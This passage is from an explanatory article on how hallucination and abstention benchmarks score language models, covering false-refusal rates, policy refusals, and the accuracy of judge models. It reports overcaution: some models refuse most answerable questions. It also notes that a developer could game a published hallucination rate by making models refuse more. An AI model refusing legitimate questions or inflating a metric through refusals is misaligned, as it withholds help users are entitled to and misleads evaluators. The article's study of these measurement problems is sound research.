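| Llama-3.1-405B | 57% | 7% | 27% | 32% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57% | 37% | 56% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 42% | 45% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 86% | 81% | 17% |

Llama-3.1-8B, which had the lowest rate on PhantomBench, declined five out of six Wikipedia questions here. The two benchmarks use different prompts, so the comparison is loose, but it fits Jung and Gonen's suspicion.

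Models roughly trade off accepting invented things against refusing real questions. Llama-3.1-405B rarely accepts an invented thing but often refuses a real question, and GPT-4o does the reverse. But Claude 3 Sonnet refuses as many real questions as Llama-3.1-405B and still accepts five times as many invented things. A test with only real questions would have given these two models the same abstention rate.

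The acceptance rate also depends on the kind of invented name. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the names that Bang and colleagues made by mixing words from the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, but 19% of the names that language models made up for businesses, events and products.

Calling a refusal "false" implies that the model could have answered correctly, but a model doesn't retain everything in its training data. Llama-3.1-8B was wrong on almost half of the questions it answered, so it would probably have been wrong on many of those it refused. Bang and colleagues also found that models refuse more often on questions from obscure pages. Some of the 83% must therefore be questions the model couldn't have answered correctly, but the benchmark can't show how many.

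### Recall and precision

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines answerable and unanswerable questions from 20 datasets and labels each question by whether the model should abstain. The unanswerable questions include unsolved problems, questions with a false premise, and questions that lack a necessary detail. For example, one user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg/kg but doesn't give the dog's weight. For some mathematics and science questions, the benchmark includes both the original and a copy without the information needed to solve it.

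Their definition of abstention is broader than the one used so far and also includes asking for clarification, correcting a false premise, and answering with sufficient caveats.

They score abstention with three measures:

- Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.
- Precision is the share of the model's abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision.

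Suppose a test has 50 answerable and 50 unanswerable questions. A cautious model abstains on 48 of the unanswerable questions and 32 of the answerable ones. A selective model abstains on 35 of the unanswerable questions and 5 of the answerable ones.

| | Cautious model | Selective model | Program that always abstains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 48/50 = 96% | 35/50 = 70% | 50/50 = 100% |
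| Precision | 48/80 = 60% | 35/40 = 87.5% | 50/100 = 50% |
| F1 | 74% | 78% | 67% |
| Share of answerable questions refused | 64% | 10% | 100% |
| PhantomBench-style rate on the unanswerable half | 4% | 30% | 0% |

The last row shows how good the cautious model would look if the test had no answerable questions. Precision shows that two in five of its abstentions were unnecessary.

Precision and F1 also depend on the share of questions that are unanswerable. The program's F1 is as high as 67% only because half of the questions are unanswerable. If one in ten were unanswerable, its precision would be 10% and its F1 18%. The cautious model's precision would fall to 14%, although it would still refuse the same 64% of answerable questions. The share of answerable questions refused is therefore easier to compare across benchmarks.

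Kirichenko and colleagues found precision close to 100% for most models on most datasets, so they concentrate on recall. This is reasonable as long as precision stays high. If developers started training models to raise recall on the benchmark, unnecessary abstentions could become common without affecting recall.

The high precision on AbstentionBench seems hard to reconcile with Llama-3.1-405B's false refusal rate of 57% on HalluLens, since Kirichenko and colleagues tested that model too. The likely explanation is that many answerable questions in AbstentionBench supply the information needed to solve them, while HalluLens tests knowledge of facts from training. Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o have almost the same average recall on AbstentionBench, 68% and 69%, despite their very different results on HalluLens. Noticing that a question leaves out a dog's weight apparently requires a different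 ability from recognising that an animal is invented.

### Policy refusals

Suppose a benchmark includes a question about the lethal dose of a common painkiller, and the model refuses to answer because its rules forbid help with self-harm. It would have refused whether or not it could produce the right figure, so the refusal is no evidence of whether it would have answered correctly or made up a figure.

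Benchmark designers can count a policy refusal as an abstention, exclude it, or report it separately. Suppose that in the original run of 100 questions, with 30 incorrect answers and 20 non-answers, 10 of the non-answers were policy refusals. Counting them as abstentions gives a rate of 30% over all questions and 54.5% over non-correct responses. Excluding them raises those rates to 33% (30/90) and 67% (30/45). The rate over attempts is 37.5% either way. If the benchmark reports the 10 policy refusals separately, readers can calculate both versions.

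KGHaluBench, like AA-Omniscience, counts a refusal as an abstention whatever the reason. Kirichenko and colleagues instead removed a set of safety questions from one of their source datasets, because they were studying uncertainty, not compliance with rules. If a remaining question triggers a refusal, though, that refusal can still count as an abstention. The judge's instructions give "I'm sorry but I cannot assist you with that" as an example of appropriate abstention when a question has a false premise.

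In HalluLens, a policy refusal could even raise the hallucination rate. The judge counts a response as a refusal only if the model cites a lack of knowledge, a lack of access to information, or uncertainty. All other responses go to a second check, which labels them correct, incorrect or unverifiable, and unverifiable ones count as hallucinations. Read literally, these rules would send "I can't help with questions about overdoses" to the second check, although a judge model might well label it a refusal anyway.

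The best way to score policy refusals depends on what the rate is for. If it measures how often a model gives false answers, policy refusals can count as abstentions, because the user got no false answer. Counting them this way is harder to defend for the rate over non-correct responses, which is meant to show what a model does when it lacks the answer. Excluding each model's policy refusals also leaves each model with a different set of questions, and could remove the topics on which a model would have done worst.

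Reporting policy refusals separately would avoid both problems, but none of these benchmarks has a label for them. The judge would need to identify the reason for each refusal, and a bare "I can't help with that" gives none. The effect could be large on some benchmarks. Anthropic's safety checks flagged 9% of AA-Omniscience questions for Claude Fable 5. If those questions had ended in refusals, they would have outnumbered the questions that Fable 5.1 later left unattempted (6.6%).

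### Should one score cover both errors?

One view is that unnecessary refusals should lower the score used to rank models. Jackson and colleagues designed the net score to measure both knowledge and hallucination in a single number. Under it, a model that withholds a correct answer doesn't get the point that answer would have earned. The practical argument is that buyers and journalists tend to compare models on one number. If that number is a hallucination rate, a developer can improve it by making the model refuse more, and a separate table of refusals may get little attention.

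The difficulty is deciding how heavily to penalize errors. At AA-Omniscience's launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a net score of about −6 and GPT-5 about −10. With the half-point penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggest, Haiku would score about 5 and GPT-5 about 14, reversing their order without any change in their responses. A single ranking can use only one penalty, though a hospital and a pub quiz team would want different ones.

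The case for a separate measure, as in HalluLens, is that the two errors can vary independently and call for different remedies. The net score also gives every abstention a zero, even when the response is more useful than a bare refusal. For example, Robertson and colleagues recommend "constructive abstention", in which the model declines to answer but tells the user where to find reliable information.

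Separate measures seem better for understanding a model, and a combined score is fine for ranking models if its penalty suits the use. If a hallucination rate is published without either, a model can easily lower it by refusing more.

To measure unnecessary refusals properly, evaluators would need to find out what the model could have answered. They could ask the declined questions again and require a best guess. If 5% of the guesses are right, abstaining was reasonable, but if 60% are right, the refusals withheld answers that most users would have wanted.

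## How does a judge model choose a label, and how is it checked?

All the counts of correct answers, errors and abstentions come from a judge model's labels, and the same response can get different labels from different judges or under different prompts.

### One judging call

One AA-Omniscience question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. The reference answer is 24.8. Suppose the tested model responds "28.0 million Btu per short ton".

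A program copies the question, the reference answer and the response into a fixed template. The template that Jackson and colleagues print first describes the judge's job and briefly defines the four labels. It then gives notes on recurring problems, such as misspelt names, and seven worked examples. In one example, the reference answer places a farm in Faulkner County, Arkansas, and the response "Polk County" is incorrect because it contradicts this. The completed template ends with the coal coke question, followed by a letter for each label, from A for correct to D for not attempted. For this question, the judge should output B, for incorrect.

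The template has no field for the tested model's name or the instructions it received. Some benchmarks leave out more. *Cortex* passes the judge only an "extracted candidate answer", so the judge may not see any doubt the model expressed elsewhere in its response.

Like any language model, the judge assigns a probability to each possible next token. At a temperature of 0 it always outputs the most probable one, and at higher temperatures it sometimes outputs another. If the judge gives label A a probability of 51% and label B 49%, it will output A every time at temperature 0. The label alone doesn't show how close the decision was. Kirichenko and colleagues found a temperature of 0 crucial to their judge's performance. This setting makes labels repeatable, but the repeated label can still be wrong.

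*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality benchmarks, records some information about close decisions. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grades each response three times, and the benchmark averages the grades. It also adds an "unknown" label for cases where the judge is unsure whether the response agrees with the reference answer.

#### Reading the letter

The program then has to turn the judge's output into a label. AA-Omniscience's template makes this harder because it has one instruction to return the name of a label and, a few lines later, another to return a single letter. If the judge returned the name and the program took the first capital letter from A to D, it would read both "CORRECT" and "INCORRECT" as C, the letter for a partial answer, and "NOT_ATTEMPTED" as A, the letter for a correct one.

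Developers also need a rule for outputs that fit no label:

- *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) counts the question as not attempted.
- Kirichenko and colleagues, who use a second judge to check whether answers are correct, leave its invalid outputs out of the accuracy calculation.
- Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, require a label, a confidence score and a short reason in a structured format, and run the judge again if the output is invalid.

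Running the judge again seems best. Counting its failures as "not attempted" credits the tested model with abstentions it never made.

### How the prompts developed

Many judge prompts are based on SimpleQA's. *SealQA* (2025), a benchmark for models with search tools, reprints much of it. The first worked example in the prompt is a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. The answer "sasha and malia obama" counts as correct despite the lower case, because only meaning matters. The hedged answer "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" also counts as correct.

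Jackson and colleagues kept most of SimpleQA's notes, including one about the height of Jason Wei, an author of the SimpleQA paper. If the reference answer is "1.73 m", the note counts "1.75" as correct because the question already specifies metres. The note is meant to show that a response can omit the unit, but it contradicts another note in the same prompt, which requires numbers to be correct to the last significant figure, so two judges could reasonably disagree about a height that is off by two centimetres.

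Their own additions suit a benchmark with many technical questions. Besides adding the label for partial answers, they require version numbers and other identifiers to match exactly, and they accept code that differs from the reference answer only in its variable names.

*SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of SimpleQA, keeps the three labels but changes the prompt to handle long, elaborate responses better. To find the original prompt's weak points, its developers collected responses from several models and had the existing judge grade each one ten times at a temperature of 2.0. If the ten labels differ, the prompt probably doesn't settle the case. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean benchmark, reports that the weak points were numeric ranges and hedged responses. The revised prompt has a note on numeric ranges, according to *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026), which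 reuses the prompt.

Repeated grading can reveal only inconsistent labels. If the judge makes the same mistake ten times out of ten, the method won't detect it.

*KoSimpleQA* reports a further error, found by comparing the judge with people: the judge too often chose "not attempted" for responses that should have been labelled "incorrect". Adding three counter-examples to the judge's prompt raised its agreement with human experts on the choice between these two labels from 75.27% to 97.58%, based on the outputs of one model, HCX SEED 14B Think.

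AbstentionBench and PhantomBench instead prompt the judge to decide only whether the response is an abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues adapted the AbstentionBench prompt from earlier work, and Jung and Gonen revised it for the invented terms in PhantomBench. The prompt's definitions cover situations such as false premises and missing context. For example, if a user asks whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds, "Leopards don't have wings" is an abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues tried adding worked examples for each situation, but this didn't improve the judge.

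Their prompt also gives the judge the benchmark's own label for whether the model should abstain, with a warning that the label may be unreliable. This seems risky, because if the label influences the judge on doubtful responses, the judge will find too many abstentions on unanswerable questions, which would raise the tested model's recall. The prompt then instructs the judge to rely mostly on the question and the reference answers. That instruction doesn't mention the response, presumably by mistake, since only the response can show whether the model abstained.

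### Could a keyword search do the job?

Searching responses for typical phrases takes much less compute than using a judge model. To estimate how often five small models refused, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues counted responses that contained "don't know", "do not know", "don't have", "do not have", "can't", "cannot" or "unable" (*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, 2025).

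Searching responses for phrases such as "can't" or "cannot" overestimates refusals. One response named a musician featured on Puff Daddy's "Can't Hold Me Down", and the search counted it as a refusal because of the title. The problem is worse when a model writes out its reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B used one of the phrases in 0.2% of its responses to trivia questions but in 22.1% of its responses to a set of reasoning questions. When one of those questions asked whether you have to pass through the circle of lust to find Saladin in Dante's *Inferno*, the model answered no, but its reasoning included the word "cannot".

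A keyword search can also miss abstentions. Jackson and colleagues give "I'm not certain of the exact value without checking a reliable source or table" as a typical non-answer, and it contains none of the seven phrases. Adding "not certain" to the list would catch it, but would also catch "I'm not certain, but I think it's 24.8", which is an answer.

On short, simple responses, a keyword search can still do well. Lu and colleagues asked models about invented people, companies and stars, and told the models to answer in a single short phrase. They compared their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a fixed list of refusal patterns such as "cannot answer" and "not specified". The two methods agreed on 96.4% of 24,000 responses. This doesn't show that either method was right, but the list takes almost no compute and always gives the same result, so developers could use it as a check when they replace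 one judge model with another.

### Choosing the judge model

Jackson and colleagues compared four candidate judges for AA-Omniscience: Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with reasoning, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking. They chose Gemini because its labels agreed best with manual grading. They don't report how many responses they graded by hand or how often each judge agreed, so readers can't tell how large Gemini's lead was. Version 1.1 differs from the launch version in both its questions and its judge, which is GPT-5.6 Luna.

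Cost often affects the choice of judge too. Jung and Gonen asked six models four types of question about more than 60,000 invented names, producing about 1.5 million responses. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge over the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro because it was faster and cheaper. *The FACTS Leaderboard* instead uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, after finding that a more powerful judge graded more accurately.

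Researchers also use the same prompt with different judges. *SealQA* runs SimpleQA's prompt on GPT-4o mini, and *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* runs it on GPT-5-mini. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* uses the *SimpleQA Verified* prompt with Qwen3-32B, and reports that hand checks on random samples found no systematic errors. The label depends on both the prompt and the model, so a check of one combination is only weak evidence about another.

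### Checks against human labels

To find out how accurate a judge is, researchers label a sample of responses themselves and compare. The table shows four such checks.

| Study | Judge | Sample | Human annotators | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 300 responses, half of them for the final test | Three of the paper's authors | 88% accuracy |
| Jung and Gonen | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 120 responses | Four graduate students, one of them an author | Matched the annotators about as well as they matched each other |
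| Lu and colleagues, invented subjects | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200 random responses, two labels | The paper's authors | 100% agreement |
| Lu and colleagues, real subjects | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 120 selected responses, three labels | Annotators with access to the reference answers | 83.3% agreement |

#### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues sampled responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, making sure to include both apparent abstentions and apparent answers. Annotators labeled the responses independently, then discussed each disagreement until they agreed on a label. The researchers used half of the sample to improve the judge and kept the other half for the final test.

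The table compares three judges. Recall is the share of human-labelled abstentions that the judge also labelled as abstentions, and precision is the share of the judge's abstention labels that were right. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, which imply that about 60 of every 150 responses were abstentions.

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Abstentions missed, per 150 responses | Answers mislabelled as abstentions, per 150 |
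| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 86% | 83% | about 10 | about 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 94% | 75% | about 15 | about 3 |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 96% | 77% | about 14 | about 2 |

The accuracies are practically equal, since each has a margin of error of about five points with 150 test responses. But the judges make different mistakes. GPT-4o almost never labels an answer as an abstention but misses nearly a quarter of the abstentions, while Llama 3.1 8B makes both errors about equally often. Kirichenko and colleagues chose Llama 3.1 8B because it was the cheapest and had the highest recall.

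The sample didn't include AbstentionBench's mathematics and science questions, or any responses from reasoning models. The paper's finding that reasoning training makes models abstain less therefore relies on a judge whose accuracy on such responses is unknown.

The Inspect Evals version of Kirichenko and colleagues' benchmark, part of a public collection of AI tests, uses Llama 3.1 8B as the judge by default but lets users choose another. Its developers tested Llama 3.1 8B on a smaller set of questions, with the same model as judge. Recall on one set of mathematics problems was 91%, close to the 93% in the paper, but on another it was 51%, compared with 65% in the paper. Overall precision was 54%, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues report that models generally had high precision. It isn't clear whether the judge, the sample or the method of calculation explains the difference.

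#### PhantomBench

Jung and Gonen used the Alternative Annotator Test, which leaves out one human annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the judge each match the remaining annotators. The judge wins if it does about as well as the person, with an allowance of 0.15 for being cheaper. The judge won against all four annotators.

This is good evidence that the judge could replace one of these annotators on this task, but it doesn't measure what share of its labels are right. If the annotators often disagreed about a certain kind of response, the judge could do equally badly on it and still win the comparison.

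#### Relational Linearity

Both results from Lu and colleagues are for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the drop from 100% to 83.3% reflects a harder task. With the invented subjects, the judge only had to decide whether a short response named a value, such as an instrument or a city. With the real subjects, it also had to compare that value with a reference answer. The researchers deliberately included ambiguous facts and facts that change over time, such as who runs a company.

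A judge that labels all 200 responses in a sample correctly may still mislabel others. If a judge mislabels 1% of responses, it would still get a random sample of 200 entirely right about one time in seven.

### Cohen's kappa

Two annotators will agree on some labels by chance, especially if one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

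Here *p*ₒ is the share of responses on which they agree. *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label at its actual rate. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

For the 120 responses about real subjects, Lu and colleagues report a κ of 0.750. With the agreement of 83.3%, this implies a chance agreement (*p*ₑ) of about one third, the value that three equally common labels would give.

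The correction matters most when abstentions are rare. Here is an invented check of 200 responses, of which people labelled 10 as abstentions.

| | Judge: answer | Judge: abstention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People: answer | 188 | 2 |
| People: abstention | 6 | 4 |

The judge agreed with the people on 192 of the 200 responses, or 96%, but missed six of the ten abstentions. People labeled 5% of responses as abstentions, and the judge labeled 3%. By chance, both would choose "abstention" 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.15% of the time and "answer" 0.95 × 0.97 = 92.15% of the time, so *p*ₑ is 92.3%. κ is therefore (0.96 − 0.923)/(1 − 0.923), or 0.48.

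Lu and colleagues' keyword list agreed with their judge at almost the same rate, 96.4%, but κ was 0.928 because refusals and answers were about equally common. In the invented sample, a judge that never used the abstention label would agree with the human labels 95% of the time and have a κ of 0.

Kappa still doesn't show which labels the judge confuses. It treats mistaking an abstention for a fabrication the same as mistaking a correct answer for a fabrication. The full table of labels shows each kind of error, and it also shows when a conclusion about abstentions depends on only ten responses. Researchers can deliberately sample more abstentions when there are too few, but the overall agreement then no longer describes the whole benchmark.

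### Clear and hedged responses

A random sample may also contain few hedged answers, which are often the hardest to label. If a judge labels 98% of clear responses correctly but only 50% of hedged ones, its overall accuracy is about 93% on a model that hedges in one response out of ten. That figure is correct for that model, but the same judge's accuracy falls to 74% on a model that hedges in half of its responses.

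Choosing a label is difficult partly because researchers disagree about which one is right. In Jackson and colleagues' prompt, a response that admits ignorance and then names two possible philosophers is "not attempted". Lu and colleagues' prompt for invented subjects counts any specific guess as a hallucination, however hedged, and *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) counts even a random guess as an attempt. A judge could follow one of these prompts perfectly and still disagree with people who use another. All three prompts label "I don't know" the same way, and likewise "Polk County", so a high agreement figure for those responses is no evidence about the disputed ones.

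A useful check would include a separate sample of hedged responses from each tested model, labelled by people who follow the same rules as the judge.

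## How far can the judge's errors move the rate?

Some judge models can label a response ambiguous when they can't classify it. The benchmark's developers must decide whether ambiguous responses count as hallucinations, and counting them can more than triple the rate.

### Ambiguous verdicts

*The Scoring Problem in Multi-Model LLM Benchmarks*, a 2026 preprint, collected 3,950 responses by testing five models on 790 questions from TruthfulQA. It scored each response under three sets of rules, which differ in how they count admissions of ignorance, policy refusals and ambiguous responses. The hallucination rate was 8.9% under the most lenient rules and 31.3% under the strictest.

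The judge found 22.4% of the responses ambiguous, which equals the gap between the lowest rate, 8.9%, and the highest, 31.3%. The strictest rules seem to count every ambiguous response as a hallucination, and the most lenient rules none of them. The figures for Llama 70B fit this reading. Its rate ran from 9.8% to 43.8%, a spread of 34 points, and 34% of its responses were ambiguous. The preprint also lists admissions of ignorance and policy refusals as causes of the problem, but they appear to contribute little or nothing to the 22.4-point spread.

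Three annotators read 100 of the ambiguous responses and found that 77% were hallucinations the judge had missed. That gives an estimated rate of 8.9 + 0.77 × 22.4 = 26.1%, which is much closer to the strict figure than to the lenient one.

The preprint calls 26.1% the ground truth, which is too strong. The 77% comes from only 100 responses, so it has a margin of error of about 8 points, and the rate could be from 24% to 28%. The researchers also stratified the sample by drawing it from set groups of responses, so it represents all ambiguous responses only if those groups had the right weights. The estimate relies on the judge's labels for the other 77.6% of responses. If the judge labelled some fabrications there as correct, the true rate is higher. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and TruthfulQA dates from 2021, so the tested models may have trained on its questions and answers.

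The result also depends on the judge. A second judge, a Claude model, found only 13.7% of the responses ambiguous. Two judges and three sets of rules give each model six possible rates, and GPT-4o's ran from 7.2% to 27.8%. The ranking of the five models changed five times across the six combinations. One reason is that 34% of the verdicts for Llama 70B were ambiguous, compared with 12.5% for Claude Sonnet, so counting them all as hallucinations raises Llama's rate by nearly three times as many points as Claude Sonnet's.

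*Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) found a similar pattern in multiple-choice questions about images. When a program can't extract an answer from a model's output, it can assign the output to one of the options or count it as no answer. On one benchmark, this choice moved the accuracy of Pixtral-12B from 44.4% to 65.6% and that of Llama-3.2-11B from 52.2% to 74.1%. It made no difference for three models that always gave a clear letter as their answer.

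### How label errors change the rate

A judge can also choose the wrong label without any sign of doubt. Let α be the share of fabrications that it labels as abstentions, and β the share of abstentions that it labels as fabrications. If the true counts are *i* and *a*, the measured number of incorrect answers is

*i*′ = *i*(1 − α) + *a*β

The first term is the fabrications that the judge catches, and the second is the abstentions that it adds by mistake.

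Suppose the judge misses 10% of fabrications (α) and counts 20% of abstentions as fabrications (β), and two models each answer 40 of 100 questions correctly. The first model fabricates 30 answers and abstains 30 times, so the judge counts 27 + 6 = 33 fabrications. The second fabricates 10 answers and abstains 50 times, so the judge counts 9 + 10 = 19.

| | Bold model, true | Bold model, measured | Cautious model, true | Cautious model, measured |
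| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incorrect answers | 30 | 33 | 10 | 19 |
| Rate over non-correct responses | 50% | 55% | 16.7% | 31.7% |
| Rate over attempts | 42.9% | 45.2% | 20% | 32.2% |
| Net score | 10 | 7 | 30 | 21 |

The judge has the same error rates for both models, but its mistakes hurt the cautious model's score far more. That model abstains more often, so the judge misclassifies more of its abstentions as errors, and it fabricates less often, so the judge misses fewer of its fabrications. More than half of the cautious model's 19 measured errors are really abstentions.

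A β of 20% is plausible. The judge that Kirichenko and colleagues chose for AbstentionBench missed 17% of abstentions, although a benchmark of factual questions might not have counted all of those as fabrications.

If *h* is the true rate over non-correct responses, the measured rate is

*h*′ = β + (1 − α − β)*h*

With the error rates above, the measured rate is 20% + 0.7*h*. A model that never fabricates would still get a rate of 20%, and a model that never abstains would get 90%. Every gap between two models shrinks to 70% of its true size, so the 33-point gap in the table becomes 23 points. The two kinds of error cancel out at *h* = β/(α + β), which is 67% here. The measured rate is too high when *h* is below that value and too low when *h* is above it.

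Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same pattern for accuracy. In their example, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. This overstates a model's accuracy if the true value is below 75% and understates it if the true value is above 75%.

As long as α and β are the same for both models and add up to less than 1, these errors can't reverse a ranking by the rate over non-correct responses, but they can reverse one by the rate over all questions. For example, one model gives 20 correct answers, 10 fabrications and 70 abstentions, and another gives 70 correct answers, 15 fabrications and 15 abstentions. Their true rates over all questions are 10% and 15%, but the measured rates are 23% and 16.5%.

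### Correcting the rate

Anyone who knows α and β can undo the errors. Confusing fabrications with abstentions doesn't change their total, so *i* + *a* is the same before and after judging, and the equation for *i*′ can be solved for *i*:

*i* = (*i*′ − β(*i* + *a*)) / (1 − α − β)

For the cautious model, this gives (19 − 0.2 × 60)/0.7 = 10, the true count.

The formula is older than language models. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It works under four conditions:

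- α + β is less than 1. If the sum is exactly 1, the judge is as likely to label an abstention "incorrect" as a fabrication, so its labels carry no information and the formula divides by zero.
- People have labelled a sample of responses, from which α and β can be estimated.
- The judge makes errors at the same rates on that sample as on the benchmark. The mix of fabrications and abstentions may differ between the two, which Lee and colleagues count as an advantage over other corrections.
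- The judge doesn't confuse either kind of response with correct or partial answers. If it does, the correction needs the full table of confusions between labels, and inverts that table as a matrix.

Meeting the second condition takes a lot of human labeling. Suppose people label 50 fabrications and 50 abstentions to estimate α and β. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives the cautious model's corrected rate of 16.7% a margin of error of about 13 points, however many questions the benchmark has. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from β, so labeling more abstentions would help. Their rule for dividing the labels suggests about three abstentions for every fabrication, which would cut the margin to about 11 points with the same 100 labels.

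But if people instead labelled 100 random non-correct responses from the cautious model and ignored the judge, the margin would be only about 7 points. For a judge that is equally good at recognising both labels, Lee and colleagues' condition implies that correction can beat plain hand-labelling only if the judge gets at least 85% of each right. At 85%, correction is better only for rates near 50%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses. None was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

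The correction can also fail completely. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged no defects in a batch of conversations with AI agents that handle transactions, but human reviewers confirmed 23. When the judge flags nothing, the formula gives zero or a negative number, so it can't recover any of the missed defects.

A very low published rate can put an upper limit on β. Gemini 4 Argon's rate on AA-Omniscience is 4%. If most of its other non-correct responses are abstentions, the judge can't have labelled more than about one in twenty abstentions as incorrect.

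### When the judge treats models differently

The correction's main attraction is that developers could estimate α and β once and reuse them for every new model. That works only if the judge errs at the same rates on all of them, and there are good reasons to doubt this. One model might abstain with a plain "I don't know", while another writes a paragraph of related facts before stating that it can't give the date. The judge is more likely to mistake the second abstention for an answer. Fabrications vary too, because a false date with a caveat looks more like an abstention than one without.

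*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a way to test whether expressions of doubt or certainty change a judge's verdict. Its dataset consists of answers that people have already graded, with common phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently" added. Because the answer itself stays the same, any change in the verdict is due to the added phrase.

Correcting a model's count with the judge's error rates on another model's answers can be worse than making no correction. Suppose the cautious model writes such clear abstentions that the judge misreads 5% of them instead of 20%. The measured count is then 9 + 2.5 = 11.5, close to the true 10. A correction that still uses 20% gives (11.5 − 12)/0.7, or −0.7 fabrications.

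Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly a judge's errors can distort results for real models. He compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology and mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, using judges that labelled each response correct or incorrect. He measured a judge's quality by Youden's *J*, which is the share of correct responses the judge recognises plus the share of incorrect ones, minus 1. *J* plays the same role as 1 − α − β, so it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one.

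| Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | Biology, Mistral Large as judge | Biology, Gemma 4 31B as judge | Mathematics, Mistral Large as judge | Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B as judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −11.5 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 | −8.9 | −5.7 |
| *J* for Gemma's responses | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
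| *J* for Qwen's responses | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but both judges scored it well behind, and the shared correction roughly doubled or tripled its apparent deficit. This is an extreme case, because both judges were nearly useless on Gemma's biology responses. The mathematics results are in a way more worrying, because the judges had fairly similar *J* values for both models and the shared correction still turned a near-tie into a clear loss for Gemma.

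Estimating the error rates separately for each model avoids the false confidence, but it made the margins of error in biology too wide to be useful. Another method, PPI++, starts from the hand-labelled accuracy and uses the judge's labels only to refine it. Its biology estimate had the right direction but put Gemma's lead at about 14 points. Fiedler recommends publishing *J* for each tested model and the difference between the *J* values, and making weaker claims when *J* is low or the difference is large.

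### Replacing the judge

Two judges can agree on nearly every response and still produce different rates. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, had two judges grade the same 2,634 answers, and they agreed on 97.6%. In 56 of the 62 disagreements, the first judge, Grok 4.3, marked the answer incorrect and the second marked it correct. The share of incorrect answers was therefore higher with the first judge, at 43.4% compared with 41.5%.

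A 1.9-point difference could easily reverse the ranking of two models graded by different judges. It matters much less when one judge grades everything. The experiment measured the effect of red herrings in the questions, and that effect was the same size with either judge.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested replacing the judge on factual questions from the trivia datasets TriviaQA and PopQA, with abstention as one of the labels. The main judge was Qwen3-30B. On about 3,300 responses, a second judge, gpt-oss-20b, agreed with it 97.5% of the time on whether the response was an abstention. When both judges labeled a response an attempt, they agreed 98.2% of the time on whether it was correct. A program that matched text against lists of accepted answers and abstention phrases agreed with the main judge less often, 93.8% of the time on abstention and 92.9% on correctness.

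Moon also checked all three against carefully settled labels for 240 random responses. The main judge matched 97.1% of the labels, gpt-oss-20b 95.4% and the program 83.8%. Using the program instead of the main judge reversed the verdict on two of the paper's hypotheses, including one about whether models' decisions to answer match the confidence they report. So a gap of about four to five points in agreement was enough to change some conclusions, though most held.

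Two judges can also seem equally reliable until partial answers get their own label. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), people and judge models labeled 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect. When correct and incomplete answers counted as one category, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each agreed with people about 84% of the time. When those labels were kept separate, agreement was 54.2% for Llama and 68.7% for Claude. Changing the judge would therefore affect results much more on a benchmark with a separate label for partial answers than on one without it.

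Rewording the judge's instructions doesn't always matter as much. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), GPT-5-mini graded 200 free-form answers to medical questions, and rewording its instructions changed no more labels than rerunning the original ones. The new wordings were meant to express the same rules, though, so this result doesn't show what would happen if the instructions defined an abstention differently.

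### Panels of judges

A common remedy is to use several judges and take the majority label. If three judges each mislabel 10% of responses, and their errors are independent, the majority label is wrong on only 2.8%. But if all three mislabel the same hedged answers, the majority label is wrong on those answers too.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far judges share their errors. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority as the right answer. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

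*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

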